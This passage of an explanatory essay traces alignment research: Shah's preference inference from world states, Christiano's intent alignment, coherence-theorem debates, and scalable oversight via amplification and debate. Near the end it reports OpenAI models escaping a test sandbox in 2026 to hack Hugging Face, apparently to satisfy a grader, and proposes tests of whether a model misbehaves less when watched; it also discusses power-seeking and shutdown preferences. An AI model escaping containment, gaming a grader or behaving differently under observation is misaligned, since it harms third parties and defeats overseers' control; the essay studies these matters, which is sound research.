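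Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two such penalties. The first, a deviation penalty, discourages any change in the features from their values when the robot arrived. The second, relative reachability, comes from a 2018 paper by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. It penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. They also compared RLSP with using the specified reward function alone. In these tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

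| Environment | Specified reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete instructions | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
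| Batteries, incomplete instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Room with a distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. Under the deviation penalty, the robot breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because a preference about its position would not help explain the snapshot.

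In the apple environment, the specified reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives, so RLSP infers that she wants apples in the basket, and the robot picks more. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether this was desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

In the battery environment, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. Alice started with two batteries and has one left. Both penalties treat using the last battery as damage. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, but it also infers that she dislikes having batteries, because the snapshot barely distinguishes the two preferences. Both inferences lead to the right behaviour here, but if Alice also needed batteries for a torch, the second could lead the robot to waste them.

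RLSP fails with the distant vase because Alice's route went nowhere near it, while the robot's route goes through it. The algorithm infers almost no penalty for breaking the vase, which is reasonable given the evidence, so the robot breaks it.

When the researchers treated every starting state as equally likely instead of giving RLSP Alice's actual one, the robot avoided the distant vase. Some of the possible histories now included began at the purple door, and Alice's shortest route from there would have broken the vase. This result is weaker than it looks, because Alice never made those journeys. The change also corrected an error in the first room. Most of the few histories that fitted the known starting state happened to cross carpets, so RLSP had inferred that Alice liked carpets. That inferred preference almost disappeared when the starting state was unknown. RLSP still succeeded in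 the other environments.

The team also gave the algorithm wrong values of T, the length of time Alice had been acting. If T was too short, RLSP could infer little from the snapshot, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If T was too long, RLSP still learned what to avoid but often failed to learn what to do, because someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't care much about apples. At worst, the robot behaved as if it had only the specified reward function, so the inference did no harm. The team warned that this might not hold outside their grid environments.

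Shah and his coauthors designed all these environments to show RLSP's properties, so the table is not a neutral comparison. Shah did not run RLSP on the environments used to test relative reachability, because nobody had been living in them. He thought that leaving out earlier human activity made the problem harder than it is in the real world.

Shah nonetheless denied that RLSP could replace impact penalties. He wanted an impact penalty to prevent catastrophes, let an AI do what people want, and work without assumptions about human values, but he thought it would be very hard to achieve all three. A weak penalty might allow a catastrophe, a strong one would block useful work, and he worried that one in between would do both. RLSP depends on human values, and Shah meant it to prevent only some bad outcomes, but a robot using it can make the changes people want.

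### How Shah connected it to the series

CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* appeared on 14 February 2019, eleven days after the last essay in the series. It announced two posts, one of which explained the algorithm to machine learning researchers. When Shah discussed the work with Alignment Forum readers, he related it to the argument he had just finished making.

Shah said that the inferred preferences were not meant to serve as a utility function, partly because an AI without a good model of human mistakes cannot do better than the people it learns from. For an AI that learns from a snapshot of the environment, this mostly means leaving things as they are. He hoped instead that AI systems could learn common-sense limits on their behaviour this way, and pointed to the future he had described in *Following human norms*, an essay in part three of the series. The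 series called this narrow value learning. When a commenter asked what would prevent a catastrophe, Shah said that an AI following human norms wouldn't do anything too crazy, but that RLSP solved none of the theoretical problems with building one. He thought the observation behind RLSP was important, but he had no account of how it would lead to safe AI.

The series did not prompt the research. The paper cites a forum post by Alex Turner on impact penalties, which the researchers last consulted on 26 September 2018, more than a month before Shah announced the series. It cites none of the eighteen essays, although the Turner citation shows that the team was willing to cite forum posts. The documented connection is Shah's own comments on how people should use the method.

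RLSP's two main assumptions resemble ones that part one of the series had questioned. The first is that Alice is noisily rational, which is a very simple mistake model. The second is that somebody has chosen suitable features. If the reward function could take any form, the algorithm could explain the snapshot by giving s₀ a reward of 1 and every other state 0. Shah was not too worried about needing to know how the world works, because a powerful AI should know such facts. He was less sure about features, which might be facts about the world or might reflect what people care about.

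Shah listed other limitations. People cannot affect quasars, so a robot cannot learn what they want from the state of a quasar. People evolved to suit parts of their environment that they never arranged, so a robot that knew only what people had changed might infer that they don't care what the air is made of, or that they want more carbon dioxide in it. RLSP assumes that one person with fixed preferences shaped the scene, but there are billions of people, whose preferences differ, change and can be manipulated by others.

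The method also assumes that Alice's plans ended when the robot arrived. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it might infer that she likes having cardboard boxes in her living room. This is the problem with long-term plans that Steinhardt and Evans had described. Shah said his team copied the assumption from a standard IRL algorithm and did not notice the mistake until they had nearly finished.

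The commenter also asked how RLSP compared with large-scale IRL, in which many people would wear recording devices for months or years. A snapshot might take less effort to collect, since it can reflect a long history that nobody recorded. Shah expected both methods to work badly, but guessed that IRL would work much better than RLSP, because the recordings contain far more data and because small errors in the features or the world model more easily distort RLSP's results. RLSP's bias towards leaving things alone might make its reward function safer to maximise, even if it captured less of what people care about.

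In the TalkRL podcast episode *Rohin Shah on Value Alignment, Learning from Human feedback, Assistance paradigm* (2022), the host asked how a robot should interpret a world that contains hunger. Shah replied that it would see lorries and cargo ships carrying food and infer that people care about eating. But if it assumed that people were noisily rational, it might also conclude from aid budgets that Western countries care only a little about feeding anyone else. He said this was perhaps not what we would want it to learn, though he thought it was in some sense accurate, judging by what those countries do rather than what they say. The robot's conclusion depends on whether it treats small aid budgets as a mistake or a preference, and it cannot tell which they are from the state of the world alone.

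### From grids to simulated robots

RLSP adds up every possible past, which is feasible only in tiny environments. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, developed a version called Deep RLSP that samples likely pasts instead. It uses three learned components in place of the hand-chosen features and the exact calculation:

- A neural network called a variational autoencoder represents each state as 30 numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the state. These numbers serve as the features.
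- An inverse policy guesses which action somebody took just before the present state.
- An inverse model of the environment guesses what state she was in when she took it.

The system steps backwards from the snapshot by using the last two components in turn. It then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reaches, taking the actions that somebody with the current reward function would take. It raises the reward for features more common in the backward runs, lowers it for those more common in the forward runs, and stops when the features are equally common in both. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants to break the vase. Forward runs will break it, but backward runs start from an intact vase, so the reward for broken vases will fall.

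The learned components need data about how the environment works, which the system can usually collect by moving at random. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, because one snapshot contains too little information to also learn the features. Lindner and colleagues kept an exact simulator for the forward runs. When they tried a learned one, the system found behaviour that worked in it but failed in the real environment. Backward runs covered at most ten steps. Going back 30 steps gave worse results, probably because errors in the inverse model accumulated.

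They first tested Deep RLSP on the earlier grids with the original features, where it behaved as RLSP had. They then moved to MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers often train simple virtual robots. For each task, they trained a robot on the true reward function, took 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of it in action, and gave Deep RLSP only those snapshots.

One comparison method, AverageFeatures, ignores the past and rewards states that resemble the average snapshot. The other, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is an established way of imitating a demonstrator. It had the advantage of also being given the action and next state for each snapshot. The table gives average scores over three runs for each number of snapshots (1, 10 and 50).

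| Task | Original robot | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
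| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

From ten snapshots, Deep RLSP achieved about half of the original robot's score when the cheetah ran forwards and 59 per cent when it ran backwards. Its pendulum scores varied so much between runs that two of the three runs must have failed almost completely each time. The hopper jumped but tended to fall forwards, which explains the difference between the last two rows.

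AverageFeatures recovered 96 per cent of the original score for running backwards, while Deep RLSP recovered 59 per cent, so these scores do not show that simulating the past helped. In MuJoCo, a state includes speeds as well as positions, so a single snapshot of a running cheetah nearly specifies the task.

Stronger evidence comes from two skills that are hard to describe with a reward function. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, although it sometimes fell on its back. It needed 50 snapshots to match a leaping cheetah fairly closely, perhaps because one mid-air snapshot gives little information about how the cheetah jumped. The methods that ignored the past produced nothing like either skill. GAIL did better than those methods, and with 50 examples its leap was slightly smoother than Deep RLSP's. Lindner and colleagues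 judged these results by watching videos because the automatic measure they tried was inconclusive.

Deep RLSP had learned reasonably good behaviour by the end of training, but one negative result came from optimising its final reward function for much longer. The leaping cheetah then jumped erratically, and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. Longer optimisation during training seemed to reduce this problem in early experiments, but it needed too much computation to test properly. The learned reward functions were therefore good enough for a weak optimiser but not for a strong one, which was the reason part one of the series gave for wanting a nearly perfect utility function.

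The method was attractive in practice because it could reduce the amount of human feedback needed. Lindner and Shah note that teaching the cheetah to run by asking a person which of two video clips is better takes 750 comparisons. But they acknowledge that the "human" and the "robot" in their experiments were the same, so the robot could copy what it inferred. In a home, a robot would have to work out what Alice wants from what she did and then act on it with a different body. The MuJoCo experiments did not test this, or whether the learned version could discover on its own that vases matter.

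### Whether the work continued

Shah wrote his doctoral dissertation on inferring preferences from the state of the world. By the time CHAI published *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), he had joined DeepMind's team working on the safety of very capable AI. The idea had not attracted many reinforcement learning researchers. The host of TalkRL said that when he saw Shah's poster at a 2018 workshop, he didn't understand why it might matter, and that he took about three and a half years to change his mind. Shah thought many people at the workshop would have considered the work competent but asked "so what". It used no deep learning or exploration, and it assumed that the robot already knew how its environment worked.

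Other researchers did cite the 2019 paper. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* cites both it and Steinhardt and Evans's essay. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) cites it alongside psychological research on how people reason backwards from what they see. That is the latest confirmed citation of either paper, though a more thorough search might find others.

More recent projects have similar aims but learn from behaviour instead of a snapshot. *PREDICT* (2024) uses language models to turn a user's actions into written preferences. In a grid world where people favour certain colours and shapes, it did 66.2 per cent better than imitating their actions. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a language model acting as a robot assistant sees examples of a user's past actions and chooses the relevant preference from a list of all possible preferences. The list serves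 much the same purpose as RLSP's hand-chosen features. Neither paper has a confirmed citation of Shah's work, and the resemblance is too general to be evidence of influence.

Deep RLSP is the latest algorithm that clearly belongs to this line of work. Progress seems to have stalled after 2021, but few citations have been confirmed, so someone may have developed the work further since.

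## From the right utility function to intent alignment

An AI that has not learned the right utility function might still be safe if it is trying to help the people it works for. Shah's series ended by recommending this as one alternative to ambitious value learning, but the idea came from Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers often call this property intent alignment, because many people use "alignment" for something broader.

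### What the definition requires

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant doing her best for her employer. She might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or not realise that her employer would mind it. She is still aligned in Christiano's sense, because he uses the word to describe her motives, not her knowledge or ability. An aligned AI could even do serious harm, for example by trying and failing to build another aligned AI.

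In Christiano's main example, an AI goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. The claim that the AI is trying to do what she wants can be read in two ways. On the *de re* reading, the claim is false, because she wants oranges and the AI isn't trying to buy them. On the *de dicto* reading, it is true, because the AI aims to do whatever she wants and is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading, so this AI counts as aligned.

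The definition makes a false mistake model less dangerous. If an AI maximises a learned utility function, any error in its assumptions about people becomes an error in what it pursues. An intent-aligned AI also needs assumptions about people, and false ones will lead it to buy the wrong fruit, but it has a reason to check them. Christiano says it should decide whether to ask its user about apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to her, how sure it already is, and how annoying she would find the question. It may misjudge this too, and fail to ask when it should. It also has to interpret her answer, so it still needs a mistake model.

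Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. He thinks it is wrong to say that an AI is "trying" to do whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness and most people are not trying to maximise that. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem, so the definition leaves some of the difficulty of value learning unresolved.

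Outcome alignment, value alignment and corrigibility are easy to confuse with intent alignment. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses "outcome alignment" to mean that an AI's effects match what is good. The forum writer Seth Herd uses "value alignment" to mean that an AI's own values are close enough to people's for it to act independently. In the series, corrigibility means that the AI keeps people informed, in charge and able to correct it. The table applies all four properties to an assistant that buys fruit for a woman who prefers oranges.

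| Property | An assistant that has it | An assistant that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Buys apples because it wrongly thinks she prefers them | Buys oranges only because the shop pays it a commission |
| Outcome alignment | Buys oranges only because the shop pays it a commission | Buys apples because it wrongly thinks she prefers them |
| Value alignment | Cares about her health for its own sake, and might refuse to buy sweets even if she insists | Buys whatever she asks for and has no view about what is good for her |
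| Corrigibility | Tells her what it plans to buy and returns the apples if she objects | Hides the receipt so that she can't send it back |

An assistant paid on commission does well until another shop offers it more to buy lemons. An assistant with good intentions will usually be corrigible too, since most people want to know how an assistant is spending their money. But it might leave its user uninformed because it decides that a message would only bother her.

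In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Christiano used the name "intent alignment" and explained why he cares so much about motives. He imagines a world where machines do almost all the important thinking, as if there were ten bad employees for every human. People might have no comparably efficient workers to replace the machines with. By the time people noticed a problem, the machines might also control whatever people would need to take the work back.

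### How the definition reached the series

Christiano published the essay on 7 April 2018, about seven months before Shah announced the series. He had previously called the problem "AI control", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and had used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI that shares human values. He says he changed his usage in 2017 after an email discussion with several people at MIRI. Bensinger disliked the word "control" and suggested "alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, which is how developers can get the AI they build to act on their behalf.

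The Alignment Forum reposted the essay in autumn 2018, in its sequence on iterated amplification, while the series was coming out. In a long comment on this copy, Shah connected the essay to the series by describing two ways of dividing up the task of building AI that does what we want. The first is to define the behaviour we want and then work out how to produce it, and ambitious value learning attempts the first of these steps. The second, which he took Christiano to be proposing, is to build an AI that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

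Shah preferred Christiano's division. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not a person who knew how to derive the best possible behaviour for his goals. He also expected its failures to be milder, because an incompetent but well-meaning AI would probably cause small problems, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that a slightly wrong definition can lead to disaster. Christiano's division also left room for people to interact with the AI as it worked. Another reason was that researchers had long modelled AI systems as expected utility maximisers, with many negative results and few positive ones.

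Shah also listed drawbacks. The idea was informal, few people had worked on it, and he suspected many researchers would object that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like an expected utility maximiser, so its designers will have to get the utility function right anyway. He did not find this objection convincing and hoped to explain why. He later added a note to the comment saying he had done so in part two of the series.

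The comment is good evidence that part two was, at least partly, a defence of intent alignment. Christiano's definition influenced the series, and Shah's closing essay links to it. But Shah's account of the idea also influenced at least one forum member, who nominated Christiano's essay as one of the best posts of 2018 primarily because of Shah's comment. Shah's January 2020 review of the field, which presents intent alignment as a way around the pitfalls of designing a utility function, also links to Christiano's essay.

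### Whether a capable AI must maximise a utility function

The case for intent alignment as an alternative depends on Shah's answer to the objection he had listed from coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will harm itself by its own standards. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If she starts with an apple, she will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She then has an apple again and three fewer pennies.

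The best-known theorem in this area is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It says that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy certain conditions, some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Shah's argument about what this means for AI has four premises:

1. Any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.
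2. Some behaviour is not directed at a goal, in the ordinary sense of the word.
3. The familiar dangers of utility maximisers come from AI that pursues goals.
4. People could build useful AI that does not pursue goals in this dangerous way.

The first two imply that a system can maximise expected utility without having goals. All four together imply that people can make AI safe without finding the right utility function.

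To show that any behaviour maximises some utility function, Shah takes an agent's complete policy and defines U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would choose action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better. Someone who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that it needs a small correction. A robot whose policy is to walk off a cliff at step three of a possible ten scores 3 in total. A robot that refuses at step three loses that point but can still score at the remaining seven steps, for a total of 9. The construction works if the score stays at zero after the first departure from the policy, because refusing then gives only 2. Shah said he had been assuming a process that never ends, in which case either version works.

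His standard example of behaviour without a goal is a robot that twitches at random. One can describe it as maximising a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but it will not gather resources or resist being switched off. The same critic objected that most arbitrary policies could never exist, because storing them would take a lookup table larger than the universe. That is true, but a twitching robot needs only a random number generator connected to its motors.

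Shah also argued that the theorem is too weak to support a prediction of disaster. In a world without chance, where an AI could foresee every result, the theorem would show only that the AI's preferences aren't circular. If the case for AI risk is sound, it should still hold in such a world, but nobody could derive a catastrophe just from the fact that an AI's preferences aren't circular.

Several critics replied that the theorems become informative if one limits what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* does this by assigning value only to the state of the world at a chosen final time, and none to the moves that lead there. Suppose an agent at the last step can reach either X or Y from any state. If it chooses X from one state and Y from another, each must be worth at least as much as the other, so the agent must be indifferent between them. In this setting,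 an observer can learn something about an agent's goals from its consistent choices.

But some ordinary goals do not fit the restriction. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and a snapshot of the world at the end would not show whether she had succeeded. Another proposal keeps whole histories but treats two of them as the same outcome if nothing in the world is likely to care about the difference. That rules out a utility function that rewards exact twitches. Shah replied that such restrictions need a reason, for example that people might deliberately build AI that cares about states of the world. He accepted that such reasons exist, but said that anyone who relies on them is arguing from facts about people and training, no longer from a theorem.

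Grace (2021) gave the most developed reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepted that a coherent agent can behave in any way at all, but thought the important question was which behaviour is likely. She also argued that outside observers cannot judge whether an agent is coherent. In her example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than she could have had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence. But if the assistant wants her to have both a good membership and more money, its own preferences give it a reason to change.

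Grace expects such an agent to become a less wasteful version of what it already was. If it is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to decide that it wants one particular sequence of trades. Becoming more consistent helps it pursue its goals, because it works against itself less. Its makers have similar reasons to correct its inconsistencies, and competition may favour agents that waste less. She thinks these pressures make goal-directed AI more likely, but she does not claim to know how strong they are, and similar pressures have not made humans coherent over hundreds of thousands of years.

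Shah thought her argument made sense, though he too was unsure how strong the effect would be. Alex Turner's theorems are also about what is likely. They show that for most reward functions, a sufficiently far-sighted optimal agent tends to keep many options open, which usually means gaining power. Twitching is the best policy for some reward functions, but those are unusual. How well this applies to real AI depends on whether training picks reward functions in anything like the way the theorems assume.

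In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez similarly calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah thought this reply relied on an interpretation of goal-directedness that he had rejected in the previous essay.

*There are no coherence theorems* makes a different criticism of the original argument. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as showing that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other. The post says that no such theorem exists, and that the mistake had gone uncorrected for more than a decade.

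Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes that the agent can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, but many people cannot do this. Someone choosing between teaching and nursing may have no preference, and still have none if the teaching job pays £100 more. If she had been indifferent, the £100 would have decided it. No utility function describes her, because it would have to score nursing as equal to both teaching jobs, even though she prefers the better-paid one. She could lose money by swapping the better-paid teaching job for nursing, and then swapping nursing for the worse-paid teaching job. But she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

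Drawing on philosophy and economics, Thornley wants to keep AI under control by designing agents that lack a preference about when people shut them down. Two theorems suggest that such agents will be rare under conditions that seem innocuous. If an agent is merely indifferent between early and late shutdown, a slight improvement to either option will make the agent prefer it. A gap in the agent's preferences would make it less sensitive to such improvements. An agent with this kind of gap is a more specific alternative to a utility maximiser than anything in part two of the series.

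The most debatable premise is that people could build useful AI without dangerous goals. A reviewer of Shah's essay agreed that the theorems do not imply that an AI would have goals, but thought humanity might need a powerful goal-directed AI to protect it from others. Shah replied that an AI could find good plans and leave people to carry them out, as Google Maps does with routes. The reviewer thought the comparison failed because Google Maps works within a model of the world that people supplied, whereas a generally intelligent system would build its own. The reviewer also argued that people who followed a plan they couldn't understand would be acting as an extension of the machine.

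Shah later became less hopeful. When he wrote the series, he did not expect deep reinforcement learning alone to lead to very general AI. He came to think this was more likely, and so expected powerful AI to be more goal-directed. He still defended the logical point, which he said limits the kinds of argument people can validly make for AI risk.

In the second half of 2026, a defender of the original argument wrote that Shah had missed how it works in practice. Reinforcement learning grades an AI on later results, the defender argued, so it will eliminate any tendency to value going in circles. Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that an AI cares about outcomes, and the second is that a very capable AI that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. The commenter accepted training on outcomes as a good reason to believe the first part, but said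 that this reason does not come from the theorems. By then the two sides were much closer than the titles of the posts suggest, since both agreed that current training methods may well produce goal-directed AI.

This result is less damaging for intent alignment than it may seem, because an AI could have the single goal of doing what its operator wants. It would be goal-directed, and one could even write down a utility function for it that referred to the operator's wishes without listing them. Designers would not need a complete account of human values in advance, but they would still need the AI to represent the operator's wishes correctly. If it maximised a distorted version of them, it would have the problem the series described.

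### The dispute over the word "alignment"

Wei Dai thought Shah's division of the problem could be useful but objected to reserving the word "alignment" for motives. This moved questions he considered urgent from alignment to competence, which made them sound less important. His main examples were helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems.

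Dai also worried that a well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values by accident. It might give people power faster than their moral thinking could develop, invent irresistible entertainments, or produce persuasive but false moral arguments. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. Dai asked how it could recognise such actions without already knowing those values. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might see every year not spent preventing space colonisation as an irreversible loss. This is a serious objection to the idea that designers can put off questions about values if the AI has good intentions, though it is strongest when the AI knows very little about what people value. Shah was less optimistic about defending people against manipulation, which requires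 a very capable AI, but thought the problem was further away.

Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to decide what research matters, and withdrew a remark in the essay that the excluded problems were much less urgent. He still wanted a word for the narrower problem, because the others probably required quite different methods.

They also disagreed about what the word originally meant. Dai said that MIRI had first used it in a broader sense, and cited Arbital, where "AI alignment" covers everything involved in developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Christiano replied that an AI that predicts the world better will also tend to produce better outcomes, so this definition does not separate alignment from ordinary progress in AI. He pointed to early MIRI writing that called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, which is close to his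 own meaning. When Dai again urged people in 2023 to return to the broader sense, Christiano added that it would let almost everyone in AI describe their work as alignment.

Bensinger also defended the broader meaning, although Christiano credits him with suggesting the narrower one. In Bensinger's account, MIRI and Stuart Russell introduced "AI alignment" to replace "Friendly AI", which made the whole problem sound like giving machines good values. Russell and later Christiano meant something different by the new term, and MIRI failed to coordinate with them. Bensinger pointed out that two countries can be aligned without caring about each other. Another participant found it odd to call an AI aligned if it wanted to kill everyone and held back only because it would fail. Bensinger conceded that outcome alignment does not by itself separate alignment from capability, but thought researchers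 needed a term for the results they ultimately care about. He had given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" the same way, and suggested saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters.

### Instruction-following and recent uses

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) used the distinction to make a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. Herd expected developers to make their first such systems follow instructions, or do what the operator means and check before acting. Developers could then avoid specifying human values precisely and permanently. The operator could also ask the system about its own workings and use its help to correct it as it became more capable.

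Herd reaches this conclusion by a different route from Shah. He expects people to build AI with real goals, and proposes making the AI's goal to do what someone else wants. He says no human is like this, but he sees no contradiction in the idea. He thinks many disagreements about the difficulty of alignment arise because optimists are thinking about getting an AI to follow instructions, while pessimists are thinking about giving it good values of its own.

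He acknowledges that perfectly understanding what someone means would require perfectly understanding her values, but instruction-following tolerates more error because the operator can explain further and the AI can ask. However, instruction-following leaves fallible and possibly selfish people in charge of very powerful systems. Herd thinks that people running AI projects will probably choose it anyway, since they would rather a system followed their own wishes than everyone's. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he was less confident than before that the approach would be easy and more confident that developers would try it, and he called it their main target in practice.

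The 2024 post links to Christiano's definition, which is evidence of Christiano's influence. Its argument for avoiding a full specification of human values resembles the end of the series, but the link does not show that Herd took the argument from the series.

Posts still link to Christiano's essay. One from December 2025 is about formal guarantees of corrigibility, and one from July 2026 is called *A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People*, a title that makes sense only if an aligned system can do terrible harm.

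A more practical use followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, a forum post of 3 August that links to Christiano's definition, proposes experiments to find out why the models broke in. Its first question is whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want it to hack Hugging Face.

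Under Christiano's definition, whether the model was intent aligned depends on what it believed OpenAI wanted. If it believed that OpenAI wanted the attack, it resembles the assistant that bought apples, and better information might be enough to correct it. Better information would not help if the model knew that OpenAI would object. The post suggests telling the model that researchers will be watching closely and seeing whether it misbehaves less. Less misbehavior would be evidence that it knew, though not conclusive evidence, because a well-meaning model might take the warning as a hint about what the researchers want.

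The best guess in *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just…* is that the models were trying to satisfy the automatic grader. The post rejects the suggestion that they were obeying their instructions too zealously. In earlier experiments, OpenAI models that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning but no safety training became more likely to side with the grader against the user or developer. The post acknowledges that this does not prove what happened at Hugging Face. Christiano had warned against inferring an AI's motives from its training objective, and the August post accordingly treats reward-seeking as a hypothesis to test. In one proposed experiment, researchers would lead the model to believe that one action earns a high score and another gets it released to the public, then see which it chooses.

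## Scalable oversight as an answer to human error

An AI that tries to do what its operator wants learns much of what she wants from her judgements, some of which will be wrong. Part one of the series concluded that it is very hard to model people's mistakes and correct for them. Researchers on scalable oversight instead try to reduce the mistakes, by using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

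Christiano worked on both problems and connected them in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). The paper explains why it does not rely on inverse reinforcement learning. To infer from people's behavior what they would want without their mental limitations, a system needs an accurate model of human thought. Such a model would be extremely complex and "not identifiable, because we never observe the ground truth about human preferences". This is essentially the argument of *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The paper's alternative is to relax the limitations in practice by giving a person helpers, and then to train the AI on what she concludes with their help.

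Suppose a town councillor has to judge a 100-page engineering report, written by an AI, that concludes a proposed footbridge is safe. On page 62 the report assumes that no more than 200 people will ever stand on the bridge at once, but the summer festival would put 900 there. The councillor can follow the summary but cannot check the engineering. If she approves reports that merely look sound, an AI trained on her approval will learn to write such reports.

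### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the AI X. H can call on several copies of X for help, and X learns from the whole team's answers as it would otherwise have learned from H alone. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a question by putting smaller questions to copies of X and combining their answers, and the system records each step.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict which smaller questions H asks and how she combines the answers.
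3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to give these answers directly, without the smaller questions.

X begins by answering at random, so the councillor can answer only the questions she could answer alone, such as how large a crowd page 62 allows for. Once X has learned to answer those, she can ask one copy of X for the figure on page 62 and another for attendance at the festival, and compare the two. Once X has learned to compare them itself, she can ask whether the report's assumptions about crowds are realistic and use the reply as one step in a larger judgement. Nobody has to read all 100 pages, because each question concerns only a small part of them. If all goes well, X will eventually approximate the work of an enormous team of copies of H.

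The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy. Even if ten copies working together do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split up a puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program played the part of H, so the experiment involved no human error. They acknowledge that their results do not show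 whether people can break down interesting real-world problems in this way.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) say in *AI safety via debate* that they came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Two AIs see the same question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each debater only for winning, so neither gains by covering for the other. To save human time, a model that predicts people's verdicts can judge most of the training debates. After training, the AI can give its opening answer without a debate.

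In the footbridge case, one debater says the report is sound. The other replies that page 62 allows for only 200 people, but the festival brings 900. The first might answer that the council closes the bridge during the festival, and the second might then produce the festival plan, which keeps the bridge open. The councillor has to check only page 62 and the festival plan.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons its line loses. To show how much a weak judge could achieve this way, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a fast algorithm H. Working alone, H can only solve problems that are quick to solve. If an AI proposes an answer x and H checks it, H can also handle problems whose solutions are quick to check. Adding an opponent who makes a reply y extends its reach further, to questions q of the form

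∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

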